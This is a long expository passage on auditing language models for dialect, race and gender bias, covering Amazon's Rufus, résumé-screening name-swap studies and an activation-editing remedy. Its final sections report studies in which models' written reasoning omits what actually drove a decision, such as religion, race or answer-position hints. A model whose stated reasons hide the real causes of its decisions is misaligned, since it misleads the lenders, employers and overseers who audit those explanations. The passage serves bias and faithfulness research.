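Studies find hidden prejudice more consistently than they find a contrast between hidden and open prejudice. *Aligning to What?* (2025) used the same kind of test on models trained with human feedback and found unfavourable associations even when the prompt mentioned African Americans directly. Kondapally and colleagues likewise found that telling a model which dialect a tweet was in made its ratings more biased. The effect on Sap and colleagues' annotators differed, but those annotators had also received an explanation of how to judge AAE. Kondapally and colleagues' finding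 also doesn't directly contradict Hofmann and colleagues, who asked about race without showing the model a text in AAE.

Kondapally and colleagues' main result was that models were more biased when they rated both versions of a tweet side by side than when they rated each one alone. An employer who uses a model to rank applicants would create a similar situation. But the study used the same 2,019 pairs that Harvey and colleagues criticise, and any difference in swearing or punctuation is easier to spot when the two versions appear together. Some other versions of Llama didn't show the increase consistently.

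### Asking Amazon's assistant about a jacket

Harvey and colleagues argue that tests with tweets and imaginary trials also reveal little about what happens to chatbot users. They propose measuring whether a product works equally well for everyone. An auditor chooses a chatbot, collects questions customers would realistically ask, rewrites them in several dialects, submits them all and compares the quality of the answers.

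They tried the method on Rufus, a shopping assistant in Amazon's app for US customers. They took Amazon's published example questions and used a program based on linguists' data to rewrite them in five dialects, including AAE, Indian English and Singaporean English. They also made versions without capital letters or punctuation, and versions with typos. This gave 720 prompts, which they entered by hand.

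Rufus gave significantly more wrong answers in AAE, Indian English and Singaporean English than in Standard American English. Many of the errors came from one grammatical feature, the omission of "is" or "are", which is common in AAE and Singaporean English. Rufus usually found the answer to "Is this jacket machine washable?" on the product's page, but when asked "This jacket machine washable?", it often searched for other jackets instead. For questions about a particular product, Rufus was wrong in 6 of 108 cases (6%) with the verb and 25 of 36 (69%) without it.

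A paired test found this flaw without access to Rufus's internals, and the result was specific enough to suggest a remedy: training the assistant on questions that omit the verb. The evidence is at level 3 because customers were using the product, though the questions came from a program, not from AAE speakers. Harvey and colleagues therefore describe their results as evidence of bias against text in a dialect, not against a group of people. They don't know how often real customers phrase questions this way, or whether Amazon has since fixed the problem.

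Sap and colleagues and Davidson and colleagues did not count posts that a platform had removed or users who had left because of the removals, just as Harvey and colleagues did not count customers who gave up on Rufus or bought the wrong jacket. To reach level 4, researchers would need a platform's records of removals and appeals, and a reliable way to tell which removed posts were harmless and which dialect they were in.

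Companies have those records, but their staff often find the public tests unsuitable. For *Understanding and Meeting Practitioner Needs When Measuring Representational Harms*, Harvey, Sheng and colleagues (2025) interviewed 12 people whose job was to evaluate systems built on language models. All of them had rejected public tests as not specific enough to their product, and many had built private ones instead. The study lists Perspective among the public tools for measuring harm to social groups. A company that relied on it to check a chatbot's answers could bring the filter's bias against AAE into the measurement.

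## Résumé screening with names swapped

From 2014, a team at Amazon built programs that read résumés and rated applicants from one to five stars. Dastin (2018) described the project for Reuters in *Amazon scraps secret AI recruiting tool that showed bias against women*, citing five people familiar with it. The team made 500 models, each for a particular job and location, and trained each one to recognise about 50,000 terms. The training data was ten years of applications to Amazon, most of them from men. The models marked down résumés that included the word "women's" and graduates of two women's colleges. They also favoured verbs more common on male engineers' résumés, such as "executed" and "captured". Amazon corrected for such terms but could not rule out that the models would penalise or favour other terms in the same way.

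Amazon noticed the problem by 2015 and had disbanded the team by early 2017. Bias was only part of the reason. The programs also recommended unqualified people, and their results were almost random. According to Dastin's sources, recruiters looked at the rankings but never relied on them alone. Amazon said its recruiters never used the tool "to evaluate candidates", but did not dispute that they had looked at the rankings. The story is a credible second-hand account of a flaw at level 3, but nobody has published the scores or counted the applicants who missed an interview because of them.

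Amazon's models were trained only on Amazon's records. An employer can now give a résumé to a general language model that was not trained on the company's hiring history, so any bias comes from the model's training or the prompt.

### A test designed for human employers

Researchers usually look for such bias with a paired test that economists first used on people. In 2004 Bertrand and Mullainathan published an experiment in which they answered job advertisements in Boston and Chicago with made-up résumés. Résumés with typically White names got 50% more callbacks than those with typically Black names, a gap of about 3.2 percentage points. Kline, Rose and Walters ran a larger version in 2022, with about 83,000 applications to 108 very large US companies. *Before a Human Reads the Name* (Keita, Alhamadani and colleagues, 2026) puts the gap in that study at 2.1 points, and *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*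 (Gao, Jiang and Yan, 2026) puts it at 1.6 points for comparisons within the same employer and occupation.

The test is easier to run on a language model than on employers. An employer would notice the same résumé arriving under two names, so field researchers must also vary the rest of the application. A model handles each request separately, so researchers can change only the name. But the field experiments recorded real employers' decisions, while experiments on models involve no real hiring decisions. A gap between a model's answers for different names is level 2 evidence.

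### The gap reverses after 2023

Gao and colleagues tested 14 models released between May 2023 and April 2026. They took 6,006 real US advertisements for entry-level jobs and wrote four pairs of candidate profiles for each, or 24,024 pairs in all. The two profiles in a pair had the same education, work history, age and gender, and only the names differed. The prompt told the model to act as a hiring manager and to answer "yes" or "no" to a telephone interview. The researchers set each model to give its most likely answer every time, to keep chance out of the results. They defined the gap in percentage points as

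$$\Delta_{\text{race}} = \left[P(\text{yes} \mid \text{White}) - P(\text{yes} \mid \text{Black})\right] \times 100$$

They measured the gender gap the same way, as the rate for men minus the rate for women. The table gives results for ten of the models. Positive numbers mean a higher rate for White or male candidates, negative numbers mean a higher rate for Black or female candidates, and brackets mark gaps small enough to be due to chance.

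| Model | "Yes" answers in the race test | Race gap | Gender gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5-turbo (2023) | 91% | +2.12 | +1.92 |
| Claude 3 Haiku (2024) | 25% | (−0.35) | −5.80 |
| GPT-4o-mini (2024) | 48% | −0.61 | −1.85 |
| Llama-3.1-8B (2024) | 42% | −3.01 | −0.84 |
| Llama-3.3-70B (2024) | 52% | (−0.16) | −0.53 |
| Gemini-2.5-flash (2025) | 40% | −0.37 | (−0.03) |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 (2025) | 44% | −1.04 | −2.12 |
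| Qwen3.5-397B (2026) | 49% | −1.04 | −0.63 |
| GPT-5.4-mini (2026) | 78% | (−0.14) | (+0.11) |
| GLM-5.1 (2026) | 65% | −1.60 | −0.67 |

Only GPT-3.5-turbo, the oldest model, favoured White names. Every later model, including the four not shown in the table, either favoured Black names or had no clear gap.

GPT-3.5-turbo gave both candidates the same answer in 94% of pairs, and those pairs contain no information about which name it favoured. McNemar's test, a standard method for paired yes-or-no results, therefore counts only the pairs with different answers. If $b$ is the number of pairs in which only the White candidate got a "yes", and $c$ the number in which only the Black candidate did, the test statistic is

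$$\chi^2 = \frac{(|b - c| - 1)^2}{b + c}$$

For GPT-3.5-turbo, $b$ was 953 and $c$ was 443:

$$\chi^2 = \frac{(510 - 1)^2}{1{,}396} = \frac{259{,}081}{1{,}396} = 185.6$$

If the names made no difference, $b$ and $c$ would be roughly equal, and the statistic would exceed 3.84 only 5% of the time. A value of 185.6 all but rules out chance. The gap is 510 pairs out of 24,024, or 2.12%. Claude 3 Haiku gave different answers in more pairs, but those pairs split almost evenly, 1,099 to 1,183, so the statistic is only 3.0.

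The test treats every pair as independent, although four pairs share each advertisement. Gao and colleagues repeated the analysis with each advertisement as a single unit and reached the same conclusions. Testing 14 models also makes it more likely that some gaps will appear significant by chance. After a correction for this, the small race gaps of Gemini-2.5-flash and Grok-4.1-fast are no longer significant.

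Gao and colleagues point out that GPT-3.5-turbo's gap is larger than the 1.6 points found for human employers. The comparison is less striking in proportion. In Boston and Chicago, applicants with Black names received about a third fewer callbacks than those with White names. GPT-3.5-turbo answered "yes" for 91% of all applicants, so those with Black names received only about 2% fewer "yes" answers. Their chance of rejection was roughly a quarter higher, at about 10% rather than 8%, which would matter more to an employer who used the model to reject applicants.

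The reversal also depends on a single early model. Gao and colleagues suggest that companies' later training, which teaches models to avoid prejudice, first overcorrected and then moved some models closer to neutral. That would fit OpenAI's three main entries, which go from +2.12 to −0.61 to −0.14, and the finding in Törnberg's dialect study that models were slightly more likely to call people with typically Black names hireable. But nobody here compared a model before and after such training, and two Llama models released four months apart differ by almost three points. GPT-oss-120b also answered "yes" to 13% of profiles in the race test but 45% in the gender test, a difference that needs explaining because the prompt was the same.

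### Four studies of the same model

Other researchers have tested GPT-3.5-turbo on résumés and got different results. The most useful comparison is a study by An, Huang, Lin and Tai, *Measuring Gender and Racial Biases in Large Language Models* (2024). They generated about 361,000 résumés for 20 kinds of entry-level job, basing the candidates' characteristics on those of real applicants and assigning the names at random. Each résumé had one name, so the study compares averages over large groups, not two versions of one person. Five models scored the résumés from 0 to 100. The team's own summary on VoxDev, *AI hiring tools exhibit complex gender and racial biases* (2025), reports that all five gave women higher scores and most gave Black men lower scores than White men.

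For *Evaluating Bias in LLMs for Job-Resume Matching*, Iso, Pezeshkpour and colleagues (2025) had 12 models rate how well a résumé fitted a job, from 1 to 10. Keita and colleagues asked five models to estimate a salary. All four studies included a version of GPT-3.5:

| Study | What GPT-3.5 had to give | Gender result | Race result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gao and colleagues | "Yes" or "no" | Men ahead by 1.92 points | White names ahead by 2.12 points |
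| An and colleagues, in VoxDev | A score out of 100 | Women ahead by about 0.45 | Compared with White men, Black women +0.38 and Black men −0.30 |
| Iso and colleagues | A score from 1 to 10 | No clear gap | No clear gap |
| Keita and colleagues | A salary in dollars | Men ahead by 1.0% to 1.4% | Differences among several groups |

The studies tested nominally the same model, so model generation can't explain these differences, although OpenAI released several versions under that name. The statistical methods account for part of the disagreement. Iso and colleagues used a form of regression that sets weak effects to exactly zero, so they could have found "no clear gap" even if a small one existed.

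Averaging scores across men and women can also hide a race gap. In An and colleagues' study, Black women had the highest scores and Black men the lowest, so pooling the genders would partly cancel the two effects and could leave almost no gap. Gao and colleagues report the race gap only for both genders together, so a null result in their table does not show that Black men were treated like White men.

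Small differences in score can also matter when employers use a cut-off. An and colleagues calculated what would happen if an employer interviewed everyone who scored at least 80 points from GPT-3.5-turbo, about 35% of applicants. Compared with White men, Black men would be 1.4 percentage points less likely to get an interview, while Black women would be 1.7 points more likely and White women 1.4 points more likely. The VoxDev article estimates that 150,000 Black men could be affected across the United States, a projection that assumes all employers would use the model in this way.

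### Common names and job-specific words

The largest headline figure comes from a different type of model. Wilson and Caliskan (2024), in *Gender, Race, and Intersectional Bias in Resume Screening via Language Model Retrieval*, tested three embedding models, which turn a whole document into one list of numbers and do not write an answer. A search program can then rank résumés $r$ by how close their lists are to that of a job description $d$:

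$$\text{sim}(r, d) = \langle v_r, v_d \rangle$$

The angle brackets mean multiplying the two lists number by number and adding up the results. Wilson and Caliskan put names at the top of 554 résumés, compared them with 571 job descriptions in nine occupations, and selected the closest 10% for each job. White names were significantly over-represented in 85.1% of the tests and Black names in 8.6%. In every test comparing White men with Black men, White men's names were selected more often.

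The 85.1% is a share of tests, each covering one model and one occupation. It does not mean that a White candidate was chosen 85% of the time, and it does not measure the size of the advantage.

The names also differed in how common they were. Wilson and Caliskan had chosen White names that occur about 5.5 times as often in a large collection of text as the Black men's names, to match the make-up of the US population. When they repeated the test with equally common names, the result reversed, with Black names ahead in 51.9% of tests and White names in 22.2%. The models seem to have favoured common names at least as much as White ones. Rare names would still put Black applicants at a disadvantage in practice, but the distinction matters for repairing the model, because removing information about race might leave a preference for common names untouched.

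Keita and colleagues made twelve versions of each of 2,484 résumés, one for each combination of two genders and six racial or ethnic groups. Five models estimated a salary for each version, once as an ordinary recruiter and once as a senior expert with fairness training. Every model gave the male versions higher estimates in both roles, by between 0.98% and 2.82%. Race gaps were less consistent. In the ordinary recruiter role, 19 of 30 comparisons between groups were significant with GPT-3.5 and none with Llama.

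However, the male and female versions differed in more than names and pronouns. The men's résumés contained words such as "decisive" and the women's words such as "empathetic", because people often describe men and women that way. To separate the two influences, the researchers took 300 résumés and crossed them, giving some male names the "female" wording and the reverse. For the ordinary recruiter, the effects on salary were:

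| Model | Male name, title and pronouns | "Male" wording | Both together |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | −0.41% (may be chance) | +1.03% | +0.62% |
| DeepSeek | +1.47% | +1.03% | +2.50% |
| Llama | +1.33% | +2.34% | +3.67% |
| Mistral | +1.19% | +2.48% | +3.67% |

With the senior expert, only Llama still gave a significantly higher salary for the male name, while the "male" wording raised the estimate in all four models. An employer may consider "decisive" a real qualification, so the middle column is weaker evidence of bias than the first. The results for GPT-4o-mini are also more consistent with those of Gao and colleagues than they first appear. The model said "yes" to women slightly more often in one study and estimated higher salaries for men in the other, but the salary gap came from the wording, and a model could in any case favour women for interviews and men for pay.

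The job advertisement can also affect the ratings. Kitahara and Yamaguchi (2026), in *Linguistic Triggers of Gender and Racial Bias in Open-Weight LLMs*, asked six small open models to rate how well jobs suited candidates whose gender or race was stated explicitly in the prompt. Words such as "competitive" in the advertisement lowered the ratings for women, and words such as "supportive" partly reversed this. Phrases such as "seamless cultural fit" lowered the ratings for candidates who weren't White. In the main gender experiment, the job titles changed along with the wording (for example, from Regional Director to Patient Care Coordinator), so the models may have been reacting partly to the type of job.

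A model's generation seems to matter within some families. Iso and colleagues found significant gender bias in about 60% of occupations and racial bias in about 80% with Meta's first Llama model, and hardly any of either with Llama 3. However, the first Llama was barely better than chance at matching people to jobs, so its preferences may have been mostly noise. The Mistral models did not improve in the same way. Biases about where a candidate had studied were more persistent, and rose from 20% of occupations with Llama 3 to 40% with Llama 3.1.

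The studies found language models biased in different directions in hiring. Each finding applies only to the model, prompt and type of output tested, so an employer who changes any of them has to test again.

### Company details undo the anti-bias instructions

The easiest remedy is to tell the model not to discriminate. Earlier studies found that this worked, but they used short, artificial prompts. Karvonen and Marks (2025), in *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, repeated the test with more of the material a real employer might include.

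In one study, researchers changed the names on 111 real résumés from information technology workers to signal race and gender. Every prompt in their main results included one of four anti-bias instructions, from a short reminder of the law to a detailed statement of fairness principles. When the prompts contained little else, the gap in interview rates between Black and White candidates stayed below about 2 percentage points in the four open models they tested. They then added a company's name, location and a description of its culture from its public careers page to the prompts. With details about Meta, the gap in Mistral Small 24B rose from 2 to 11 points. OpenAI's GPT-4o, Anthropic's Claude 4 Sonnet and Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash developed gaps of 6 to 9 points. The largest average gap in any setting was 12 points.

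Whenever a clear gap appeared, it favoured Black candidates over White ones and women over men. Karvonen and Marks suspected that the diversity language from Meta's careers page caused the gap, but it remained about the same when they removed that language. Every prompt included an anti-bias instruction, so their main results do not show whether those instructions pushed the models in that direction.

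Small changes to the prompt had unpredictable effects. With Meta's details in the prompt, the gap in the three commercial models disappeared when the models had to give some reasoning before answering. It came back when the prompt also limited interviews to the top 10% of candidates. The reasoning never mentioned race or gender, so reading it would not have revealed the bias.

These gaps are several times as large as those Gao and colleagues found, even though both studies gave the model a company name. Gao and colleagues did not use careers pages or anti-bias instructions, and their profiles were short structured records. Any of these differences could explain the larger gaps.

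Instructions to ignore gender can also be ineffective in Japanese. For *Gender Bias in LLM Hiring Decisions*, Hoffstedde, Hirota and colleagues (2026) converted 60 résumés into the standard Japanese format and had five models score them under male and female names. Résumés with female names scored an average of 0.16 points higher on a scale from 1 to 10. Telling the models in Japanese to disregard the candidate's name and gender made no meaningful difference, but deleting the name removed nearly the whole gap.

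Deleting names is therefore worth trying, though it has drawbacks. GPT-4o refused to answer 42% of the requests in which a privacy filter had replaced the name with a placeholder. A résumé without a name is not always neutral either. *Fairness Is Not Enough* (2025) found that some models scored certain résumés lower once they had any name, while others scored some résumés higher. Other details can also reveal the same information as a name. Karvonen and Marks replaced the names with membership of a college alumni group, using two historically Black colleges, Howard and Morehouse, and two with mostly White students, Georgetown and Emory. With Meta's details in the prompt, the models again favoured the candidates whose college suggested they were Black.

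### Moving an activation to the midpoint

Karvonen and Marks then tried to remove the influence of race and gender inside the model. They used a four-step process to look for a direction in the activations that corresponded to each attribute.

First, they ran the model on two sets of texts, such as descriptions of White people and descriptions of Black people, and averaged its activations $h(x)$ over each set:

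$$r_{+} = \mathbb{E}_{x \in X_{+}}[h(x)], \qquad r_{-} = \mathbb{E}_{x \in X_{-}}[h(x)]$$

The texts were short scenarios that a language model had written for an earlier study of discrimination. None of them came from the résumés.

Second, they subtracted one average from the other. Some of the numbers in a model's activations vary far more than others for reasons unrelated to race, so they divided each difference by that number's usual spread $\sigma$, plus a tiny constant $\epsilon$ to avoid dividing by zero:

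$$\tilde{d} = \frac{r_{+} - r_{-}}{\sigma + \epsilon}$$

They then rescaled the result to a length of 1, which gives the direction $u$.

Third, they found where each group's average lies along the direction and took the point halfway between:

$$m = \tfrac{1}{2}\left(\langle r_{+}, u \rangle + \langle r_{-}, u \rangle\right)$$

Fourth, while the model was reading a résumé, they moved every activation $v$ to that midpoint along both the race direction and the gender direction:

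$$v' = v - \sum_{d \in \{\text{race, gender}\}} \left(\langle v, u_d \rangle - m_d\right) u_d$$

An invented example shows the effect, using only the race direction and activations of two numbers. Suppose the averages are (4, 5) for the White group and (1, 1) for the Black group, and both numbers have a spread of 1. Dividing the difference, (3, 4), by its length, 5, gives the direction (0.6, 0.8). The two averages lie at 6.4 and 1.4 along it, with a midpoint of 3.9.

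Now suppose the same résumé gives (5, 2) with a White name and (4.4, 1.2) with a Black one.

| | White name | Black name |
|---|---|---|
| Activation | (5, 2) | (4.4, 1.2) |
| Position along the direction | 3.0 + 1.6 = 4.6 | 2.64 + 0.96 = 3.6 |
| Distance from the midpoint | +0.7 | −0.3 |
| Correction | −0.7 × (0.6, 0.8) | +0.3 × (0.6, 0.8) |
| Activation after the edit | (4.58, 1.44) | (4.58, 1.44) |

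The two versions are now identical, so the later layers can no longer process them differently. The edit works perfectly in this example because the names differed only along the direction. In a real model, changing the name also changes other things, including how familiar the name is, and the edit doesn't remove those differences.

A simpler method is to set the position along the direction to zero. Karvonen and Marks found that this worked for two of the models but left Google's Gemma 3 models unable to give valid answers. In the example, zero lies well outside the range between the two groups, so the edit would produce activations unlike those the model normally has. The midpoint is closer to what the later layers normally receive.

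### What the edit fixed and what it cost

The edit reduced the gaps in all four open models, usually to less than 1 point and always to less than 2.5. It also worked for the résumés that revealed race only through a college, although the direction came from texts that used no such clue. This is fairly strong evidence that the models had inferred race from the college and used it. Howard and Georgetown may differ in other ways that could matter to employers, such as prestige, but texts that varied only race would be unlikely to produce a direction for prestige.

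Karvonen and Marks checked for side effects with MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering many school and university subjects.

| Model | Before the edit | After the edit |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral Small 24B | 79.92% | 79.82% |
| Gemma 2 27B | 75.67% | 75.19% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 77.29% | 76.18% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 73.19% | 69.48% |

The loss in exam score is trivial for the first two models and noticeable for the last. In settings where the models had shown no bias, their average acceptance rates changed by at most 1.8%. Neither check shows whether the edited models still picked the right people, because an exam score measures general knowledge and an acceptance rate can stay the same while the accepted candidates change.

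The activation edit is one of the best examples so far of using an explanation method to repair a model. Kennedy and colleagues' penalty on group terms required a list of words and retraining the hate-speech classifier. The activation edit needs no retraining, and it worked on clues that nobody had listed. It is also a causal test, because changing the activations changed the decisions, which connects a flaw inside the model (level 1) to a flaw in its answers (level 2).

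However, Karvonen and Marks found the flaw through paired tests with longer prompts, not through this method, and they had to decide in advance to look for race and gender bias. Someone who had never thought of age or disability would not have computed a direction for either. The edit blocks the effect, but it does not explain why a paragraph about Meta's culture makes a model favour one group.

A remaining gap of 2.5 points would be small compared with the original 11 or 12, but larger than the 2.12 points that Gao and colleagues treat as discrimination in GPT-3.5-turbo and the 2.1 points in the large field experiment on employers. Gaps this small are also hard to measure precisely with only 111 résumés.

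The edit requires access to a model's activations, so Karvonen and Marks could not try it on the three commercial models whose bias they had measured. An employer could use it only with an open model, unless a company such as OpenAI applied it to its own models.

### Real applicants without name swaps

Karvonen and Marks acknowledge that their tests usually had no detailed job description, which any real screening system would have. The tests also covered only two races and two genders. Name swaps don't show how much the groups' real résumés differ, how a commercial product combines a model's answer with other information, or what a recruiter does with the result.

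One study used real applications. For *Evaluating the Promise and Pitfalls of LLMs in Hiring Decisions*, Anzenberg, Samajpati and colleagues (2025) took about 10,000 recent pairs of candidates and jobs from the records of their employer Eightfold, which sells hiring software. The candidates had stated their own race or gender. The researchers removed names and other personal details, had several general language models score the résumés, and counted everyone at or above a model's median score as selected. They then calculated an impact ratio:

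$$\text{IR} = \frac{\text{selection rate of the lowest group}}{\text{selection rate of the highest group}}$$

US regulators treat a ratio below 0.8 between two groups' rates as a warning sign. With GPT-4o, the rate was 59.3% for Native American candidates and 76.6% for Asian candidates, a ratio of 0.774. The rates for Black and White candidates were 65.9% and 68.5%, a ratio of 0.96, so the comparison that name-swapping studies usually make accounts for little of GPT-4o's low ratio. Eightfold's own product had a ratio of 0.957 across racial groups.

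The company had an interest in that result, and the ratio, unlike a paired test with identical qualifications, cannot separate bias from differences in qualifications. But a paired test of names would have found nothing here, because the names had already been removed. The study also counted a model as accurate when it agreed with employers' decisions, such as whom to invite or hire. A model can do well on that measure by copying employers' prejudices, as Amazon's programs did.

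Even these scores did not decide anyone's application, because the researchers produced them afterwards. Reaching level 4 would require the scores that a product gave to real applicants, the employer's decisions and some way to tell what would have happened without the software. A human reviewer may not stop a biased score from leading to a rejection. In one experiment that Kitahara and Yamaguchi cite, people followed a biased system's recommendations up to 90% of the time. Employers and their suppliers hold the records and may have to disclose some of them in lawsuits such as the one against the software company Workday.

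## Decisions whose stated reasons leave out the cause

Many current models write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they answer. A lender or employer can check this text for the reasons the model turned somebody down. But the text doesn't always give the real reasons, so the model can still be a black box.

However, the reasoning is itself an output. The model generates the reasoning $c$ from the input $x$, and then the answer $y$ from both:

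$$P(y \mid x) = \sum_c P(c \mid x)\, P(y \mid x, c)$$

The input appears in both terms on the right. An applicant's name can therefore affect the reasoning the model writes and then affect the answer directly, even if the reasoning never mentions the name.

Turpin and colleagues first demonstrated this clearly in 2023, in an experiment described by Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) in *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability*. They gave GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0 multiple-choice prompts whose example questions always had the correct option in the same position, such as B. The models often chose that position even when it was wrong, and accuracy fell by as much as 36%. They wrote detailed justifications for the wrong answers and never mentioned the pattern. Newer models acknowledge such influences somewhat more often. When researchers put an answer in the prompt, Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged using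 it about 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 about 39%.

In these experiments, the researchers already knew what had influenced the answer. Karvonen and Marks likewise knew to look for race and gender when they found that models' hiring decisions depended on them, though neither appeared in the reasoning as a factor. It is harder to find hidden influences that nobody has thought of.

### An automated search

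*Biases in the Blind Spot* (Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues, 2026) describes a program that looks for these unstated causes using only a model's outputs. The program sorts a collection of applications into ten groups of similar ones and takes three from each. OpenAI's model o3 reads these 30 applications and proposes factors that might sway a decision, without seeing any of the tested model's decisions.

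For each factor, another model writes two versions of an application, one with the factor added or strengthened and one with it removed or reversed. A separate model checks whether the two versions differ in any other way. This check eliminated 42% of the proposed factors.

The model under test then gives its reasoning and a decision for both versions. McNemar's test, which Gao and colleagues also used for résumés, shows whether the decisions flip more often in one direction than in the other. A factor counts as hidden if it shifts decisions significantly and the model's reasoning cites it in at most 30% of the pairs that flipped. Merely repeating that an applicant is Hindu doesn't count as citing religion, but calling religion irrelevant does. To save money, the program drops any factor that the model cites in more than 30% of its decisions on the original applications.

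Testing many factors produces false alarms. In the loan task, 84 factors reached the testing stage for Claude Sonnet 4. If none of them had any effect, the usual 5% threshold would still flag about four. Arcuschin and colleagues used the Bonferroni correction, which divides the threshold $\alpha$ by the number of factors $|C|$:

$$\alpha' = \frac{\alpha}{|C|} = \frac{0.05}{84} \approx 0.0006$$

This keeps the chance of even one false alarm among the 84 factors below 5%. The program also checks the results several times as it works through the applications. Each check adds another chance of a false alarm, so the threshold is stricter early on. Halfway through, a factor in this example would need a p-value of about one in a million. With thresholds this strict, the program will miss some real but small effects.

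### What the search found

The researchers tested seven models: Claude Sonnet 4, GPT-4.1, QwQ-32B, Grok 4.1 Fast, Gemini 2.5 Flash and two sizes of Gemma 3. The models decided whether to interview 1,336 job candidates, approve 2,500 loans and admit 1,500 university applicants. The table shows how much each hidden factor changed the share of "yes" decisions.

| Task | Who or what the models favoured | Models affected | Size in percentage points |
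|---|---|---|---|
| Hiring | Women | 5 | 2.8 to 5.1 |
| Hiring | Black candidates | 5 | 2.7 to 5.1 |
| Hiring | Fluency in Spanish | 1 | 4.0 |
| Loans | Women | 5 | 1.5 to 2.8 |
| Loans | Ethnic minorities | 2 | 2.0 to 6.0 |
| Loans | Minority religions | 1 | 3.7 |
| Loans | Good English | 3 | 2.1 to 4.8 |
| Loans | Formal writing | 2 | 3.3 to 4.4 |
| University | Women | 3 | 2.6 to 6.0 |
| University | Ethnic minorities | 4 | 2.6 to 5.8 |

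Every hidden gender effect favoured women and every hidden race effect favoured the minority group, much as in most of the résumé studies of recent models. Arcuschin and colleagues suggest that safety training may have overcorrected, but say they have no direct evidence for this. Their 52 findings include some factors more than once. In hiring, for example, gender appears in six versions, some changing pronouns and others changing first names.

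A factor missing from the table may still have affected the model's decisions. The loan test for Claude Sonnet 4 began with 152 factors. It dropped 68 because the model cited them too often in its ordinary decisions, and another 59 because the model cited them too often in the pairs that flipped. A further 22 had no significant effect, which left three. A factor that the model cited in 31% of flipped pairs would be dropped, even though the model didn't cite it in the other 69%.

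Grok 4.1 Fast had no hidden biases in university admissions and few elsewhere, mainly because it mentions demographics so often. It mentioned one race-related factor in 67.5% of its ordinary answers, compared with 6% for GPT-4.1. In admissions decisions it cited an applicant's background as a point in their favour, while in loan decisions it called such details irrelevant. A reader of Grok's reasoning could tell that the model had detected race, but not whether race had changed the decision.

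The program also misses some hidden factors. When the researchers secretly instructed a Gemma model to favour certain applicants, the program detected 34 of 40 such preferences. In five repeat runs of the loan test on the smaller Gemma, the program found a gender effect every time but an ethnicity effect only twice.

All of this is level 2 evidence. The loan and university applications were synthetic, and no real applicant's case depended on the answers.

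### One sentence about religion

Two loan applications from an applicant called Miguel Garcia were identical except for a sentence about his religion. Claude Sonnet 4 approved one and rejected the other, and neither explanation cited religion. In explaining the rejection, the model treated his ratio of debt to income as an insurmountable problem, but in explaining the approval, it treated the same ratio as outweighed by his creditworthiness.

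Either explanation would look reasonable on its own. A loan officer who checked it would find a correctly copied number and a plausible argument about it. The problem is visible only when the two explanations are compared.

Across 2,500 such pairs, Claude approved applicants from minority religions 3.7 percentage points more often, or about 92 more approvals. The p-value for this difference was about one in a million, well below the corrected significance threshold. Claude cited religion in only 12.4% of the pairs where its two decisions differed.

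That p-value and the size of the gap imply that roughly 350 pairs flipped, about 220 in favour of the minority religion and 130 against it. Many of these flips were probably due to chance, because the researchers took only one answer per version and used a setting that lets a model answer the same question differently each time. The surplus of flips in favour of the minority religion shows that religion influenced Claude's decisions overall, but not that it decided Miguel Garcia's case, which may have been one of the chance flips.

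The same model also explained a janitor's reported income of $156,564 differently depending on his race. When the application described him as Caucasian, the model wrote that the income was implausible for a janitor and raised the possibility of fraud. When it described him as African American, the model called the same figure a "strong income level" and approved the loan. Across the loan test, race changed the approval rate by 6.0 points, but the model cited it in only 1.7% of the pairs where the decision changed.

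### Spanish, grammar and casual writing

Audits for discrimination usually test gender, race and perhaps religion, so they would miss some of the biases the program found. QwQ-32B was more likely to approve candidates to interview for a technical job at Meta if their résumés listed Spanish, which the job did not require. In one pair of résumés, it rejected the version without Spanish, citing the candidate's lack of direct technical experience. It approved the same résumé with Spanish added, and the stated reason was that her skills matched Meta's needs.

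The researchers then tried several languages on four other models, using 200 résumés for each. Fluency in Spanish raised the interview rate by 3.5 to 5.0 points, while French and German made little difference. Mandarin had a clear effect on only one model. This suggests that the models' decisions depended partly on the ethnicity that Spanish implies and not only on the usefulness of the skill. The evidence is weak, though, because none of these results remained statistically significant after correction for multiple tests.

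Both Gemma models favoured loan applications written in formal English. One applicant, with a high income and a good credit score, wanted to borrow $73,937 for a holiday. When he wrote that he had been "pretty good about handling my money", the larger Gemma called the holiday a "significant red flag" and rejected the application. When he wrote that he had been "diligently managing" his finances, it approved the loan on the grounds that his financial strength outweighed the concern. The model cited tone in only 2.4% of the pairs where a change in tone flipped the decision.

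Arcuschin and colleagues use "bias" for any systematic shift in decisions, whether or not it is unfair. Someone therefore has to judge whether a factor is appropriate for the task. Religion has no legitimate place in a loan decision. Good English may be relevant to a job that involves writing, but it is weak evidence of whether somebody will repay a loan, and preferring it puts immigrants at a disadvantage. Formality is harder to judge, because a lender might argue that a carefully written application is a sign of a careful borrower. The lender would at least have to make that argument openly, which it can't do if it doesn't know that formality affects the decision.

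A hidden effect can be smaller than one the model cites. In the hiring task, good English changed the interview rate by 21.5 points, far more than any effect in the table. The program did not report it as hidden because the model cited it in 79% of its answers.

### Does written reasoning explain a decision?

Barez and colleagues argue that a chain of thought alone is not enough to explain a model's decision. They set four conditions for a faithful explanation. Each step must matter to the answer, and the answer must depend on the reasoning given. The explanation must also include every critical cause and have sound logic, but it doesn't have to describe every calculation inside the model.

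Besides hidden hints, Barez and colleagues describe cases in which a model wrongly calculates the long side of a triangle as 16, then uses the correct value of 13 in a later step without comment. Some of the work must have happened outside the text. They attribute this partly to the transformer's design, which lets a model process several routes to an answer in parallel while the text describes only one.

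They also found that 21.7% of 1,000 recent papers on chain of thought relied on the written reasoning as a true account of the model's computation for a central method or safety claim. Among the 35 medical papers, the share was 40%. GPT-4o did most of the classification from excerpts, so the exact percentages are uncertain, but the practice is clearly common.

Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, reply that an explanation can leave something out and still be partly true. They gave models hints such as "A Stanford professor thinks the answer is A" and selected cases where the answer changed but the reasoning did not mention the hint. To find out whether the reasoning had nevertheless contributed, they removed the hint from the question and kept the reasoning $c_h$ that the model had written under its influence. They compared the result with that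 for the original reasoning $c$:

$$\text{indirect effect} = \mathbb{E}\left[p_h(x, c_h) - p_h(x, c)\right]$$

Here $p_h$ is the probability of the hinted answer. If it is 20% with the original reasoning and 45% with the altered reasoning, the change in the text alone has raised it by 25 percentage points. The professor's hint had a clear indirect effect in all three small models and on all three sets of questions.

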